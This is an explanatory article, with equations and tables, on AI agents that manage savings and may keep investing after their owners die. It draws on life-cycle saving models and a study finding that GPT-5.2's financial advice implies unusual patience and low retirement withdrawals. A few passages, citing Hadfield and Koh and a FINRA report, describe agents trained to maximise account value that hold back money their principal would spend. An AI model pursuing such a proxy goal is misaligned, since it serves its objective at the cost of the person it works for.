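# When AI agents save beyond their owners' lifetimes

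## What happens when an AI agent's saving horizon is longer than its owner's life?

An AI agent is an AI system that makes decisions and acts on a person's behalf, and people have begun to let such agents manage money. Economists call that person the principal. Stockbrokers, lawyers and trustees have served principals for centuries, and economics and law both deal at length with what can go wrong between principal and agent. AI agents raise an old problem in a new form, because a principal's instructions, and the account they govern, can continue after the principal dies.

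Suppose a woman who is 40 in 2026 connects an AI agent to her brokerage account and tells it to manage her savings for the long run. The agent buys shares, reinvests the dividends and, once she retires, releases some money each year for her to live on. She dies in 2071, at 85. Nobody has changed the agent's instructions, so it is still reinvesting in 2072.

People can already let AI agents trade for them. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026) reports that Robinhood, a US retail brokerage, now lets customers connect AI agents from other companies and have them place share trades in their accounts. Axios' *Public launches AI-powered brokerage* (2025) reports that Public, a rival brokerage, planned an AI portfolio manager for early 2026 that would carry out recurring actions for its users. Nobody has yet had the chance to observe what happens to such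 arrangements over 45 years and then after the owner's death.

### What a mortal saver weighs up

The discount rate measures how much less a saver values a benefit for each year it is delayed, so a patient saver has a low rate. Over long periods, small differences in the rate greatly change what a later payment is worth today. Schwartz (2012), in *The Perpetual Corporation*, compares two riskless investments, one paying $1 a year for 100 years and the other paying nothing for 100 years and then $100,000. At a discount rate of 10%, the yearly payments are worth about $10 today and the single payment about $7. At 8%, the yearly payments are worth $12.50 and the single payment $45. At 3%, the yearly payments are worth $32 and the single payment over $5,000.

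One reason to discount future spending is that the saver may die before then. Death risk, written λ, is the yearly chance that the principal dies. If λ is 2%, her chance of being alive in ten years is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. So even if she has no other reason to prefer the present, $100 of her own spending ten years from now should be worth about $82 to her today. If λ is 10%, as in late old age, it should be worth about $35.

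Schwartz goes further and attributes all of this personal discounting to mortality, concluding that an investor certain to survive should have a rate at or near zero. That conclusion is probably too strong. In a 2004 experiment that Schwartz cites, with 123 adults aged 19 to 89, the oldest did discount most steeply, especially over long delays. But there is also some evidence that discount rates fall from childhood to middle age before they rise again, which death risk alone cannot explain. Still, death risk is a reason to spend on oneself sooner, and it grows with age. An agent that leaves it out will save too much, and the error will grow as its principal ages.

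She may care about what happens after her death. A bequest is wealth that passes to others when its owner dies, and a bequest motive is the wish to leave it. Much inherited wealth is instead what economists call an accidental bequest, left only because the owner died before spending it. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on wealth in an automated economy, puts the accidental share at around half. These owners were not necessarily foolish to keep the money. At 80, the woman cannot know whether she will die at 85 or at 100, so she has to save something for the longer life.

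An annuity removes this worry. It is a contract in which the buyer pays a sum now and the seller pays her an income for as long as she lives. Money left in the pool by buyers who die early goes to those still living, and this extra return is called the mortality credit.

In a trust, a settlor gives property to a trustee, who manages it for beneficiaries or for a stated purpose. The trust can continue on the settlor's terms after the settlor dies. Lawyers call it dead-hand control when a dead person's instructions still govern property. A trust that the law allows to last forever, or for many centuries, is called a perpetual trust or dynasty trust.

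### Three meanings of "undying"

Popular writing on AI and money often calls AI agents immortal. CryptoSlate's *When immortal AIs start saving in Bitcoin forever* imagines a digital wallet with "No heirs, no estate, no retirement date" that keeps adding to its balance for centuries, and quotes several cryptocurrency businesspeople on what would follow. The same article concedes that hardware fails, software degrades and budgets end. "Immortal" has several meanings here that need to be separated.

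A saving horizon longer than the owner's life can mean software that keeps running. This reading is the least plausible, since AI companies replace their models, and it also matters least. The program the woman connects in 2026 need not survive until 2071, because her instruction is a line of text that a provider can pass to each new model. University endowments, the invested funds that support a university's work, have similarly continued for generations as their staff retired and died. Software that ran forever would also do no harm by itself. If her instruction had read "when I die, pay everything to my daughter and close the account", the agent could keep running after her death without saving another dollar of hers.

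It can also mean an objective with no end date, such as "for the long run". Some human institutions adopt such objectives on purpose. *Spending Like You'll Live Forever* (2021), a research note from the investment firm Elm Wealth, quotes the economist James Tobin's view from 1974 that the trustees of an endowment should have "a zero subjective rate of time preference", meaning that they should count a benefit to a future generation exactly as they count one today. There is a case for this at a university, which expects to have students in every generation. Elm Wealth has doubts even there, because a very long life is still not an endless one, and it warns against spending so little that accumulating capital becomes an end in itself. An agent could pursue such an objective for one woman even though it makes no sense for her unless she has some purpose beyond her own life.

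Finally, the undying thing can be an account or a legal entity that outlasts its founder, such as a business corporation. In the eighteenth century the English jurist William Blackstone called the corporation "a person that never dies", and, as Schwartz notes, Delaware's corporation statute still grants "perpetual existence" unless the founding document provides otherwise. In practice nearly every corporation ends at some point, and the average one may well have a shorter life than the average person. But when one winds up, its assets can pass to another and stay invested. In any case, the account holding the woman's savings only has to outlast her.

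The saving continues past the owner's death if the agent's objective is open-ended and the account can outlast her, whatever software manages the money. Removing either condition stops it. If the entity holding the money could last but the objective has an end date, nothing accumulates after that date. Private equity funds work roughly this way, since most run for a fixed term, usually ten years, then sell their holdings and pay their investors. If the objective is open-ended but the account closes at her death, an executor distributes what is in it. The agent may have kept her poorer than necessary while she lived, but the accumulation stops in 2071.

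### Surplus patience

Only part of that saving is a problem. Surplus patience is the amount an agent saves beyond what its principal would choose to save herself if she understood her position. Her choice would depend on her discount rate, her risk of dying, the returns available and the people she wants to provide for, including through a bequest.

In an invented example, a 75-year-old principal has $1 million. She wants to leave her daughter $200,000 and keep a reserve in case she lives to 100. With both in mind, she would choose to spend $60,000 this year, but the agent releases only $35,000, so this year's surplus patience is $25,000. The daughter's $200,000 doesn't count as surplus patience, because the principal wants to provide for her child. The reserve doesn't count either, because it was a sensible precaution given what she knew at the time. The reserve becomes an accidental bequest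 if she dies at 76 without touching it, so surplus patience adds to accidental bequests but isn't their only source.

An owner's past habits are the wrong standard for judging how much her agent saves. Someone who regrets spending every pay cheque may ask an agent for restraint, in which case the extra saving is what she wanted.

The definition still works after she dies. Surplus is then the saving that neither she nor anyone she cares about asked for. If she meant her daughter to have the money at once, every further year of reinvestment is surplus. If the daughter inherits and tells the agent to carry on, the daughter is now the principal and her preferences are the standard. If the woman wanted a fund that pays for scholarships in perpetuity, the agent is doing as she asked. People may still object that the dead should not control so much for so long, but that is an objection to dead-hand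 control, not to an agent that saves too much.

The line will often be hard to draw, because many people have never worked out how much they want to leave, and an agent cannot infer a preference that its owner has not formed.

### Why a faithful agent leaves no surplus

The fact that an AI agent does not age gives it no reason to save somebody else's money for ever. A perfectly faithful agent would use its owner's discount rate, death risk and bequest motive, and after her death it would pay out what she wanted to the people she had in mind. Its own lifespan would not enter the calculation, just as a financial adviser of 30 does not plan an 80-year-old client's spending around the adviser's own life expectancy. One of the sceptics in the CryptoSlate article makes much the same point: "AI agents will use whatever they are coded to use."

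A badly specified goal is the most obvious possible cause of a surplus. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) argues that just as no contract between a principal and an agent can cover every contingency, no developer can fully describe what a person would want in every situation. AI agents are built to optimise, the paper says, yet "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Suppose the developer trained the woman's agent to maximise the value of her account. Every dollar she spends lowers that value, so the agent always has a reason to release less, and her death ends the withdrawals altogether. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned of the general risk in its 2026 report, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. It said that poorly tuned reward functions, the scores that steer an AI system's behaviour, could push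 agents towards decisions that hurt investors.

Hadfield and Koh note that when AI agents buy things for people in a large market, independent mistakes that average out to zero don't distort prices, but mistakes that all lean in the same direction do. Too much patience would be a mistake of the second kind, particularly if millions of accounts ran on copies of a few models.

A surplus can also come from a default, with nobody having chosen a bad goal at all. An agent has to assume some degree of patience if its principal does not state one, and the assumption feeds straight into the spending rate, written *m*, which is the share of wealth spent each year. Elm Wealth works out the best rate for an endowment with a given set of investment prospects and changes only the rate of time preference, meaning the discount rate it applies to the benefits of spending:

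| Time preference | Best spending rate (*m*) | Spending per year on $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4.2% | $42,000 |
| 2% | 2.4% | $24,000 |
| 0% | 1.6% | $16,000 |

These rates suit a fund that expects to last forever. A 75-year-old woman would ordinarily want to spend a larger share of her savings than any of them allows, and an agent that applied the rate in the bottom row would save too much on her behalf. There is some reason to take this possibility seriously, because Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Financial Advice* that the saving advice of OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 implied unusually high patience and too few withdrawals from savings in retirement.

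While she is alive, she can correct either fault. If she notices that she is living on less than she could afford, she can tell the agent to spend more. Her death makes the instructions impossible for her to revise, which is a separate cause of the problem. Even wording that suited her perfectly in 2070 may fit badly in 2090, if her daughter is old or ill and the terms still require the agent to reinvest.

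Developers can build in some protection. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, directs them to follow the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. It also requires any grant of autonomy to include a shutdown timer, after which the assistant stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. If the user has died, the timer should stop the agent unless the developer approves a new scope, which the Model Spec also allows. Stopping the agent would end its trading, but the shares would stay in the account and nobody would be paid. The Model Spec also covers only OpenAI's models, which the company says do not yet fully follow it.

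Some principals will want long saving horizons rather than protection from them. Trammell expects wealthy families to look for ways to bind their heirs, through trusts that stop descendants from spending quickly and perhaps through AI agents, which may be easier than people to commit to a fixed policy. If a principal sincerely wants this, the saving reflects her wishes and there is no surplus. The same trusts and agents become a problem when they lock in a goal she never meant to set.

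Whatever its cause, a surplus that the owner cannot spend still belongs to someone. While it stays invested, someone collects fees for managing the shares, a government may tax them, and the businesses in which the agent invests have the use of the capital. The woman's daughter may get all of it, some of it, or nothing for decades. Who receives the money that the agent saved but its principal never wanted saved?

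## How much of the money would the owner never get to spend?

The amount the woman's agent withholds from her depends on the share of her wealth it releases each year and on when she dies, which nobody knows in advance. Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965) added an unknown date of death to the standard economic model of saving. The finance professor Moshe Milevsky recalls in *My Lunch with Professor Menahem Yaari* that people in most earlier models of saving died at a fixed, known time. Yaari wanted to explain behaviour, particularly why people spend their savings so slowly around retirement, but he accepted that planners could also use the model to give advice. Here we use it that way, to work out what the agent should have done.

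### Why death risk adds to the discount rate

In the simplest version of Yaari's problem, the woman has some wealth, no wage or pension, and no wish to leave anything to anyone. Her unspent wealth earns a safe return, r. She can't go into debt, because lenders don't want her to die owing them money. She also can't buy an annuity. Yaari solved the case in which she can, too, and the answer is very different.

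She chooses how much to spend at each future date t, written c(t). Economists describe the benefit she gets from spending with a utility function, u(c). It rises with spending but by less and less, so an extra $1,000 matters more to her in a year when she spends little than in a year when she spends a lot. She wants the plan with the highest expected utility over her life.

Two things reduce the weight of a distant date in that plan. One is her ordinary impatience, the discount rate ρ, which multiplies the utility of spending at date t by e^(−ρt). The other is the chance that she won't be there. If her death risk is a constant λ, she is still alive at date t with probability e^(−λt) . Her plan therefore has to maximise the sum, over all future dates, of

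e^(−ρt) × e^(−λt) × u(c(t)) = e^(−(ρ+λ)t) × u(c(t))

The two rates add. Merton (1971) proved a more general version of this that also covers risky investments, provided that the date of death is independent of everything else in the problem. Merton concluded that a person with a constant death risk "acts as if he will live forever", but with the death risk serving as a discount rate. An agent can therefore correctly plan over an endless horizon for a mortal owner, as long as it includes λ in the discount rate.

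The economist Irving Fisher had made the point without the mathematics in 1930. *Spending Retirement on Planet Vulcan* (Milevsky and Huang, 2011) quotes his description of an ageing man who wonders "instead of piling up for the remote future, why shouldn't I enjoy myself".

### From a discount rate to a spending rate

Suppose her utility is the logarithm of her spending, so a 1% rise in spending does her the same amount of good whether she lives on $20,000 or $200,000. On her best plan, she can't gain by moving a dollar from one date to another. A dollar she saves earns r, but she discounts its benefit at the rate ρ + λ, so her spending should grow at r − ρ − λ a year, or shrink if that number is negative.

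Now take a stream of spending that starts at c₀ and grows at that rate, and discount it at r to find its present value, meaning the sum that would pay for it today. The r in the growth rate cancels the r in the discounting, which leaves c₀/(ρ + λ). A plan that uses up exactly what she has must cost exactly her wealth, W, so c₀ = (ρ + λ)W. The same reasoning applies at every later date. Her spending rate is therefore constant:

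m = ρ + λ

The result does not depend on the return on her investments. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but it also makes her richer, so she can spend more now. With logarithmic utility, these two effects cancel exactly. Merton likewise found that, in the logarithmic case, changing the assumptions about share prices does not change the spending rule.

An agent that ignores its owner's death and discounts at its own rate, δ, solves the same problem without λ, so its spending rate is m = δ.

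To see what she gets out of either rule, follow her wealth. It grows at r − m a year, so after t years it is worth W × e^(−mt) in today's money (discounted at r), and the spending at that date is m times as much. She is alive to enjoy it with probability e^(−λt). Adding up over all dates gives the expected share of her initial wealth that she consumes while alive:

share = ∫₀^∞ m × e^(−mt) × e^(−λt) dt = m/(m + λ)

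If the owner spends her remaining wealth at a rate of m a year and her risk of dying is λ a year, then in expected present value she spends a share m/(m + λ) of the money and leaves λ/(m + λ) when she dies. The formula holds for any constant spending rate, however the agent arrived at it, so it can measure the damage from a careless default as well as from a wrong discount rate.

### A worked example

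Suppose the return is 5% a year, the owner's discount rate is 2%, the agent's is 0.5%, and the owner has a constant 2% risk of dying each year. She would then live another 50 years on average.

| | Her own plan | The agent's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Spending rate (*m*) | 4% | 0.5% |
| Spending in the first year, on $1 million | $40,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected share consumed while alive | 67% | 20% |
| Wealth after 50 years, if she is still alive | 1.65 times the start | 9.5 times the start |
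| Expected wealth at death, undiscounted | 2 times the start | no finite value |

Even under her own plan, the owner leaves a third of the money unspent on average, as an accidental bequest. The agent's plan leaves a further 47% of her wealth unspent, and this extra amount is the surplus.

The agent's payments to her grow by 4.5% a year, while those under her own plan would grow by 1%, so the agent's payments catch up after 59 years. She has about a 30% chance of living that long. Assuming logarithmic utility, having $1 million under the agent's plan is worth as much to her as having $300,000 and spending it as she would choose.

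The last row of the table shows her expected wealth at death, averaged over all the dates at which she might die. A later death leaves more money because the account has had longer to grow. Under her own plan, though, wealth grows at 1% a year while her chance of still being alive shrinks at 2%. Each later year therefore adds less to the average, and the total converges to λ/(λ − (r − m)), which is 2%/(2% − 1%), or twice the starting sum.

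Under the agent's plan, wealth grows at 4.5% a year, which is more than the 2% yearly chance of death. Each later year therefore adds more to the average amount left at death than the year before, and the total grows without limit as more years are counted. Deaths within the first 50 years contribute about 2 times her starting wealth, those within the first century about 9 times, and those within two centuries about 118 times.

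Any estate actually inherited would still be finite. The owner has an even chance of dying within 35 years, in which case the agent will have multiplied her money by less than five. The average is infinite because her risk of death stays constant, which gives her a 2% chance of living another 200 years. The example also keeps the return at 5% however much agents save, which may be reasonable for one account but not for a large part of the economy.

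### An agent that never spends

The owner's share falls as the agent's spending rate falls. It is 9% if the agent spends 0.2% a year and 2% if it spends 0.05%. If the agent spends nothing, she consumes nothing and her wealth grows at the full 5%. An agent whose only goal was to increase the size of her account would do this unless someone made it pay out.

No one who values only consumption could want such a plan, however patient she was. Economists express this as the transversality condition, which every optimal plan of this kind has to meet. The present value of the wealth that is still unspent must shrink towards zero as time goes on:

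e^(−rt) × W(t) → 0 as t → ∞

Suppose a plan would leave some amount Z, in today's money, unspent forever. Then at every future date the account holds at least Z plus the interest on it, beyond what it needs for all later payments. The owner could spend Z today and still make every later payment in full. She would be better off now and no worse off at any other time, so the original plan can't have been the best one. *Exercise 12.1*, a textbook proof, gives the same argument in yearly steps.

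That argument doesn't depend on how long the woman lives or how heavily she discounts the future, so it also applies to an immortal. But it is a weak test, because the agent in the worked example passes it with a plan that is bad for her. The agent passes because, although its wealth grows by 4.5% a year, the present value of that wealth shrinks by 0.5% a year. Its plan would be ideal for an immortal with a discount rate of 0.5%.

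Under the rule m = δ, an agent with a discount rate of exactly zero spends nothing, which fails the condition. With no impatience, no death and no end date, it has no best plan, because it could always do better by waiting a little longer to spend. The economist Miles Kimball notes in *Finding the Optimal Infinite-Horizon Propensity to Consume* that spending rates of zero or below make "very weird things" happen over an infinite horizon but are harmless over a finite one. In his example, someone with a formula rate of zero and 40 years to live should spend a fortieth of her wealth, or 2.5%, this year. A perfectly patient agent is therefore safe enough if it has an end date.

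### How much depends on logarithmic utility

Economists often use logarithmic utility because it is convenient, and here it makes a large difference. A more general family of utility functions has a parameter, γ, for how strongly someone dislikes uneven spending, and the logarithm is the case γ = 1. Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury (2012), in *Optimal Retirement Consumption with a Stochastic Force of Mortality*, derive the best spending path for the whole family. With a constant death risk, it implies a spending rate of

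m = r − (r − ρ − λ)/γ

For the agent, δ replaces ρ + λ. In the next table, the other numbers are the same as in the worked example, and the agent is assumed to know the owner's γ.

| γ | Her spending rate | Her share | Agent's spending rate | Her share under the agent | Agent's wealth after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 67% | 0.5% | 20% | 9.5 times |
| 2 | 4.5% | 69% | 2.75% | 58% | 3.1 times |
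| 4 | 4.75% | 70% | 3.9% | 66% | 1.8 times |

Most of the surplus is gone by γ = 4. Someone who wants a steady standard of living doesn't want to be poor now and very rich in 60 years, so an agent planning for an immortal with those tastes will spend most of the interest as it comes in, whatever its discount rate. Kimball considers values of 1/γ from 0.1 to about 0.6 plausible. Over that range, the agent's mistake costs the owner about 2% to 15% of her wealth rather than 47%.

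Kimball adds that some economists put 1/γ as high as 2, which would make the problem much worse. The owner's rate would be 3%, while the formula would give the agent a rate of minus 4%, so in practice the agent would always prefer to wait.

The 20% figure is therefore not a forecast for a typical saver whose agent's only error is to ignore her mortality. It does hold for any agent that releases 0.5% a year, because m/(m + λ) doesn't depend on her utility function. If the agent instead released the 1.6% a year that Elm Wealth calculated for an endowment with no time preference, she would get to spend 44%.

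### Death risk that rises with age

An adult's risk of dying rises with age. Huang and colleagues model this with the Gompertz law, a standard actuarial formula in which the risk grows exponentially. In their figures, loosely based on Americans who buy annuities, the annual risk is 0.8% at 65, 2.3% at 75, 6.7% at 85 and 19% at 95. A 65-year-old therefore has a 57% chance of reaching 85 and a 5% chance of reaching 100.

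The spending rate then has to rise too. *A life-cycle overlapping-generations model of the small open economy* (Heijdra and Romp, 2008) proves that with logarithmic utility the rate is at least ρ plus the current death risk, and that it increases with age. The households in the model can buy annuities, but in the logarithmic case the formula for the spending rate is the same without them. The best rate is 1 divided by the price of an annuity paying $1 a year for life, calculated with ρ as the interest rate. *Optimal Investment-Consumption Strategies under Uncertain Lifetimes* (Harcourt, Ulm and Daglish) finds that a rule of this form also holds for a broader class of preferences.

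With ρ at 2% and Huang and colleagues' death rates, a woman who retires at 65 should spend about 6% of her wealth in the first year. If she is still alive, she should spend about 9% of what is left at 75 and about 15% at 85. She can expect to consume 79% of her money over her retirement, compared with 10% if an agent keeps releasing 0.5% a year.

Expected wealth at death is now finite under both plans, because hardly anyone lives past 105. At a 5% return, it is about 0.4 times the starting sum under her own plan and 2.8 times under the agent's.

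Rising death risk also restores much of the surplus that a higher γ removed. Milevsky and Huang consider a 65-year-old with $100, a 2.5% return, a 2.5% discount rate and γ = 4. She should spend $4.61 in the first year, $4.44 at 75, $3.59 at 90 and $2.18 at 100. Her spending falls because she plans to be poorer in years she will probably not live to see.

Suppose her agent has the right discount rate and γ, and its only error is to ignore death. It will pay her the interest, $2.50 a year, until she dies, and leave the $100 untouched. In present value, she can expect to consume 39% of her wealth, compared with 68% under her own plan. This is probably a better guide than the worked example to what ignoring death alone would cost a retired person.

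A pension widens the gap further. In *Why Do Some Households Save So Little?*, Leung (2000) proves that someone who has an income for life, cannot buy annuities and has no wish to leave a bequest should spend all her savings before the maximum age she could reach, then live on the income. In Milevsky and Huang's example, a pension of $5 a year raises the best first withdrawal from $4.61 to $5.55, and the savings run out after about 35 years. An agent that can see its owner's brokerage account but not her pension will not account for this, even if it knows her age.

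An uncertain lifespan gives people a reason to save more, because they may live long, and a reason to save less, because they may die before spending the money. James Davies calculated in 1981 that people should usually save more than if they knew when they would die. Leung repeated the calculation, allowing for the date at which savings run out, and found that in almost all cases they should spend faster instead. Compared with an immortal who has the same discount rate, a mortal with logarithmic utility should always spend a larger share of her money, because the death rate λ can only add to the discount rate ρ.

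Her death risk will also change in ways that no table predicts. In the simple model, a diagnosis that permanently raised it from 2% to 10% would raise her best spending rate from 4% to 12%. Huang and colleagues compare people who can adjust to such news with people who must follow a fixed schedule. With logarithmic utility, both should start by spending the same amount. If γ is above 1, the person who can adjust should start by spending slightly more, since she can cut back later if her health holds up. But an agent that never learns of the diagnosis will spend at the wrong rate after it, even if its original plan was perfect.

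### If people lived much longer

Longer lives help, but slowly. Keeping ρ at 2%, the agent at 0.5% and utility logarithmic, the shares change as follows:

| Death risk (λ) | Average years left | Her share, own plan | Her share, agent's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 67% | 20% |
| 1% | 100 | 75% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 83% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95% | 83% |

Even if the owner had an average of 200 years left to live, she would never get to spend a third of her wealth because the agent would save too much of it. The account would also hold far more money by the time she died. After 100 years, the agent would have multiplied her money by 90.

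If the owner's risk of death is 1% a year, her expected wealth at death is infinite even under her own plan, because she would spend 3% of her wealth a year and it would still grow at 2%, faster than the death risk. So an enormous expected estate doesn't prove that an agent has saved too much. That depends on how the agent's spending compares with what she would have spent herself.

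## Do today's AI systems save more than their users would want?

Today's AI systems probably advise retirees to save more than they would want. For people still working, the answer depends on whom the systems are compared with. Choukhmane and colleagues collected the questions that ordinary Americans would ask a chatbot about their money, then simulated the lives of people who followed the answers every year. The simulated people accumulated more wealth than a standard model of saving can easily explain, and they spent little of it after they stopped work. These results cover only advice, because nobody has yet tracked agents that control their owners' accounts over a lifetime.

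### How the study worked

The team recruited 1,000 US adults through the survey platform Prolific, and kept 952 after removing those whose answers looked AI-written or were too vague. Each person wrote three prompts, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year and one asking how to invest. The three prompts together averaged 97 words, and fewer than half the respondents mentioned a dollar amount.

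The researchers then created 1,000 simulated people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. Each year, the simulation gives each person a prompt from a real respondent of similar age, income and employment status, with the numbers changed to fit the simulated person. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answers in 200 words or fewer, and a smaller model converts the answer into dollar amounts. The simulation then applies that year's pay rises, job losses and investment returns, and repeats the process with the new balance.

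One prompt came from a 25-year-old who wanted to "go out more and enjoy my life" while still saving, and who said they found it hard to justify spending. The simulation applied this prompt to a 26-year-old with take-home pay of $62,223. GPT-5.2 suggested putting $300 to $600 a month in a separate account for fun and automatically investing 15% to 25% of gross pay. This advice converted to $44,378 of spending and $17,845 of saving, or 29% of take-home pay, which is a lot for someone who had asked for help with spending.

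For comparison, the team solved a life-cycle model, a more detailed successor to Yaari's, for people with the same luck in pay and investments. The model includes taxes, unemployment, Social Security and US death rates by age. The people in it get no benefit from money they leave behind.

### A discount rate below zero

The researchers worked out how patient the people in the model would have to be to build up as much wealth as those who followed the AI. They searched a grid of preferences for the pair that best matched wealth relative to income from age 23 to 64 and the share of savings held in stocks throughout life. The first preference is the discount factor, β, the weight a person gives to a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. A discount rate of 2% corresponds to a β of about 0.98. The second is γ, the dislike of uneven spending from the previous section, which in this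 model also measures dislike of risk.

| Model giving the advice | Prompts | β | Equivalent discount rate | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Ordinary | 1.034 | −3.3% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Ordinary | 1.054 | −5.1% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Ordinary | 1.032 | −3.1% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Structured "academic" | 0.990 | 1.0% | 4.7 |

A β above 1 means that a person cares more about next year than about this one, which hardly anyone does. With a β of 1.034, a benefit at age 65 counts almost twice as much as the same benefit at 45.

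Ignoring death can't explain the figure. The life-cycle model accounts for the risk of death separately from the discount rate, and few people die before 65. An adviser that used an ordinary discount rate but ignored death would therefore look only slightly more patient than normal over those years. GPT-5.2's advice implies more patience than that, as if saving were worthwhile for its own sake.

The negative discount rates sound more extreme than the behaviour they describe. When γ is above 5, the discount rate has little effect on spending, so only a very unusual rate can account for a moderate amount of extra saving. In the simple spending-rate formula, lowering the discount rate from 1.0% to −3.3% reduces yearly spending by about 0.8% of wealth, or $8,000 on $1 million.

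The averages for people in work show when the extra wealth appears:

| Age | Wealth, AI advice | Wealth, life-cycle model | Yearly spending, AI advice | Yearly spending, life-cycle model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–29 | $47,000 | $70,000 | $35,000 | $25,000 |
| 30–39 | $216,000 | $335,000 | $48,000 | $43,000 |
| 40–49 | $618,000 | $736,000 | $54,000 | $65,000 |
| 50–59 | $1,350,000 | $1,124,000 | $55,000 | $86,000 |
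| 60–64 | $2,148,000 | $1,316,000 | $53,000 | $99,000 |

Until their fifties, people who follow the AI's advice have less saved than people in the model. The people in the model save 40% of their pay in their twenties, perhaps because the table uses the unusually patient preferences fitted to the AI's own advice. If so, people with normal preferences would have saved less at every age.

In middle age, people in the model start to spend more of their money, and by their early sixties they spend about twice what they earn. People who follow the AI keep saving, putting away 14% of their pay in their fifties and 7% in their early sixties, although they already have more than $1 million on average. Their spending barely changes after 40. Much of the excess saving therefore occurs because they never switch from saving to spending.

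### Four per cent a year

The same thing happens after 65, where the evidence is strongest. More than 98% of the withdrawals that GPT-5.2 recommended were 4% of savings or less. The 4% figure is a well-known rule of thumb from 1990s research on how much retirees could take out without running short, and many human advisers use it too. Almost nobody in the life-cycle model withdrew so little.

The researchers gave the people in that comparison the preferences they had fitted to GPT-5.2, including a β of 1.034, which means caring more about next year than this one. Even with those preferences, people would have withdrawn more than the AI recommended. A fixed withdrawal rule can explain this gap where patience can't, because the rule stays at 4% while the owner's risk of death rises.

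At the death rates used in the previous section, a woman who retires at 65 and always withdraws 4% of her balance can expect to consume about 54% of her savings, in present value. Under the plans worked out in that section, she would consume between 68% and 79%, depending on how much she dislikes uneven spending. If she doesn't want to leave a bequest, the 4% rule creates a surplus of roughly 14% to 25% of her savings at retirement.

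Under the study's assumptions, a portfolio half in stocks earns about 4% a year after inflation and tax. A woman who retired with $2 million and withdrew 4% a year would therefore still have about $2 million at 89, on average. Many of the simulated retirees would spend even less, because 4% was close to the most that GPT-5.2 ever recommended.

The method might have exaggerated the result. When an answer gave no amount for spending or saving, the second AI model assumed that the person would spend exactly their income and leave their savings alone. The team checked this by giving GPT-5.2 the person's full finances and asking for dollar amounts directly. The share of withdrawals at or below 4% fell only from 98% to 92%, so the conversion step is not the main cause of the low withdrawals. A more serious weakness is that all the retirement prompts came from 132 retired people, and the survey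 had almost no respondents over 80. The study is therefore weak evidence of how an AI would answer an 88-year-old who described her own situation.

The advice was also too cautious in bad years. When simulated workers lost their jobs, their income halved, and GPT-5.2 had them cut their spending by about half too, even though most had plenty of savings. People in the life-cycle model hardly cut back at all. Savings are partly for such years, so an agent that protected the balance during one would harm its owner long before she died.

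### Would the users have wanted this?

Whether the extra wealth is surplus patience depends on how much the users wanted to leave to others. Choukhmane and colleagues assume that users wanted to leave nothing. They acknowledge that a wish to leave bequests could explain some of the saving, but note that respondents rarely mentioned one.

That silence is weak evidence that respondents didn't want to leave money, because the survey asked about their situation, spending and investments. Someone who typed 97 words about rent and a retirement account may still want her daughter to have the house. If many respondents did want to leave money, some of the apparent excess is what they would have chosen. But GPT-5.2 recommended low withdrawals to nearly everyone without information on who had such a wish, and the money is surplus for those with nobody to provide for.

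The researchers also suggest that the AI may aim high because people usually save less than they are told to. If a user tends to save only two-thirds of any target, an adviser who wants her to save 10% might sensibly tell her to save 15%. The researchers have no direct evidence that the models do this. If they do, the habit becomes a problem when an AI agent controls the account, because it will save the full 15% instead of the intended 10%.

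The advice looks much better when compared with how people actually behave. In every age group, more than a fifth of respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, while nearly all the simulated people who followed the AI's advice had more than that by age 30. Someone with no savings at 35 would probably be glad of an agent that made her save, so little of that saving would be more than she wanted. The same habits become a problem when the agent manages her money at 75.

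### What a better prompt changes

The last row of the discount-rate table shows that GPT-5.2 could give more suitable advice. For that test, the researchers replaced the ordinary prompts with one of their own. They told the model to act as a financial adviser trained in life-cycle planning, and gave it full details of the person's income and savings, along with assumptions about returns, taxes and life expectancy. The implied discount rate rose to 1%, and withdrawals were no longer bunched at or below 4%. Retirees ran down more of their savings, and workers who lost their jobs cut their spending by less.

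"Regular people are not writing their prompts the way a finance professor is," Choukhmane told MIT Sloan.

The academic prompt also stated that the person had no dependents or bequest motive and did not care about wealth after death. GPT-5.2 may therefore have planned better because the prompt brought up life-cycle planning, or because it stated for the first time that nobody else needed the money. Knowing the person's finances was not enough, as the 92% figure shows. An experiment that changed only the sentence about bequests would be easy to run and would show how much the models save for heirs whom nobody has mentioned.

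The finding is fairly encouraging for agents. A chatbot user has to know what to ask, but a brokerage could write such instructions once for all its customers and ask each one about heirs and health at sign-up. The models respond to what people tell them. When a prompt mentioned financial hardship, for instance, GPT-5.2 lowered the recommended saving rate by about 10 percentage points.

Individual users will still get different answers. When the team sent the same person's prompts to GPT-5.2 five times, its recommendations for yearly spending typically varied by about $3,200. Quartz (2026) reports on another study, in the *Journal of Financial Planning*, in which seven AI tools gave inconsistent recommendations on retirement withdrawals and other matters. But all three models that Choukhmane and colleagues tested, from two companies, lean towards saving.

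### Asking the models directly

Psychologists measure patience by offering people a smaller sum soon or a larger one later. They usually summarise the answers with a hyperbolic formula, in which a reward A after a delay of D days is worth

A/(1 + kD)

today. A higher k means less patience. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave AI models a standard set of 27 such choices, the Kirby questionnaire. The models had a k below 0.005 per day, three to eight times lower than the 0.013 of human controls. An eighth of the human figure is about 0.0016.

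| | k per day | Value today of $100 in a year | Equivalent yearly interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human controls | 0.013 | $17 | 475% |
| Upper limit for the AI models | 0.005 | $35 | 183% |
| Most patient end of the AI range | 0.0016 | $63 | 58% |
| Saver at a market rate of 5% | – | $95 | 5% |

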